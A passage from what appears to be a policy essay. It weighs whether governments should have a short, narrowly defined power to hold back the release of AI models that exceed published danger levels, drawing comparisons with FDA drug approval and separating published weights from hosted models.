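Most of the other safeguards also depend on the developer's consent. If testers can't block a release, the company can limit their access, dispute their findings and release the model anyway. Advice can still be useful. The FDA often asks committees of outside experts to vote on a drug, and it usually follows their recommendations, according to the review article *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. When it disagrees with a committee, it is usually the more cautious of the two. But the FDA has the power to refuse a drug, whereas AI testers are advising a company that wants to sell the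 model.

Woodcock's answer to the drug study relied on the same power. She could say that a deadline didn't force her agency to approve anything because it could always turn a drug down, but American testers of AI have no power to refuse a release.

### A narrow power to stop a release

One possible compromise is to let officials briefly delay a model's release in a few defined cases. They might be able to do so only if the model exceeded a published danger level and its safeguards failed a test that another laboratory could repeat. The delay could last 14 days, with one 14-day extension if a court or an independent panel agreed. If officials did nothing, the developer could release the model.

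The best reason for such a power is that some mistakes, such as publishing weights too early, are permanent, while a hold would last at most four weeks. The power would also give developers a reason to cooperate with voluntary testing, even if officials hardly ever used it. If officials held one release in 50 for the full 28 days, the average delay across all releases would be just over half a day. Because the rule would apply to every developer in the country, a careful company wouldn't fall behind a domestic competitor that ignored a warning.

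The American government also showed with Fable 5 that it will act without a suitable law. If it lacks a narrow power, it may improvise one, which is harder for companies to predict.

Opponents can point to the FDA's history. Carpenter and colleagues note that from the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how long the agency took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. An agency that can reject a product can also block it by delaying a decision. The 28-day limit is meant to prevent this, but the drug studies suggest that a tight limit may lead to worse decisions. Officials may also prefer to hold a model when in doubt, because the public will blame them for an attack but won't notice a flaw that defenders would have fixed sooner with the model.

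A bigger worry is that a government could use even a short hold for political reasons, to punish a company just before an important launch. This is easy to imagine after the four-day directorship at the American testing centre. The panel could refuse to extend the hold, but the company would already have lost two weeks, so the panel should probably have to approve the first hold too.

A hold in one country also can't stop developers elsewhere from releasing similar models. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a Chinese developer may soon offer the same dangerous ability. A hold can still help, because software companies could use those months to fix the flaws that the held model finds.

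On balance, the case for a power to stop release is strong for published weights and much weaker for hosted models. A developer can switch off a hosted model, so a well-designed power to withdraw it would provide most of the same protection without delaying the launch. For weights, only a hold before publication works. A suitable authority would still be needed to impose it, and neither the Commerce Department nor the NSA should be able to do so alone, because both have other interests in AI.
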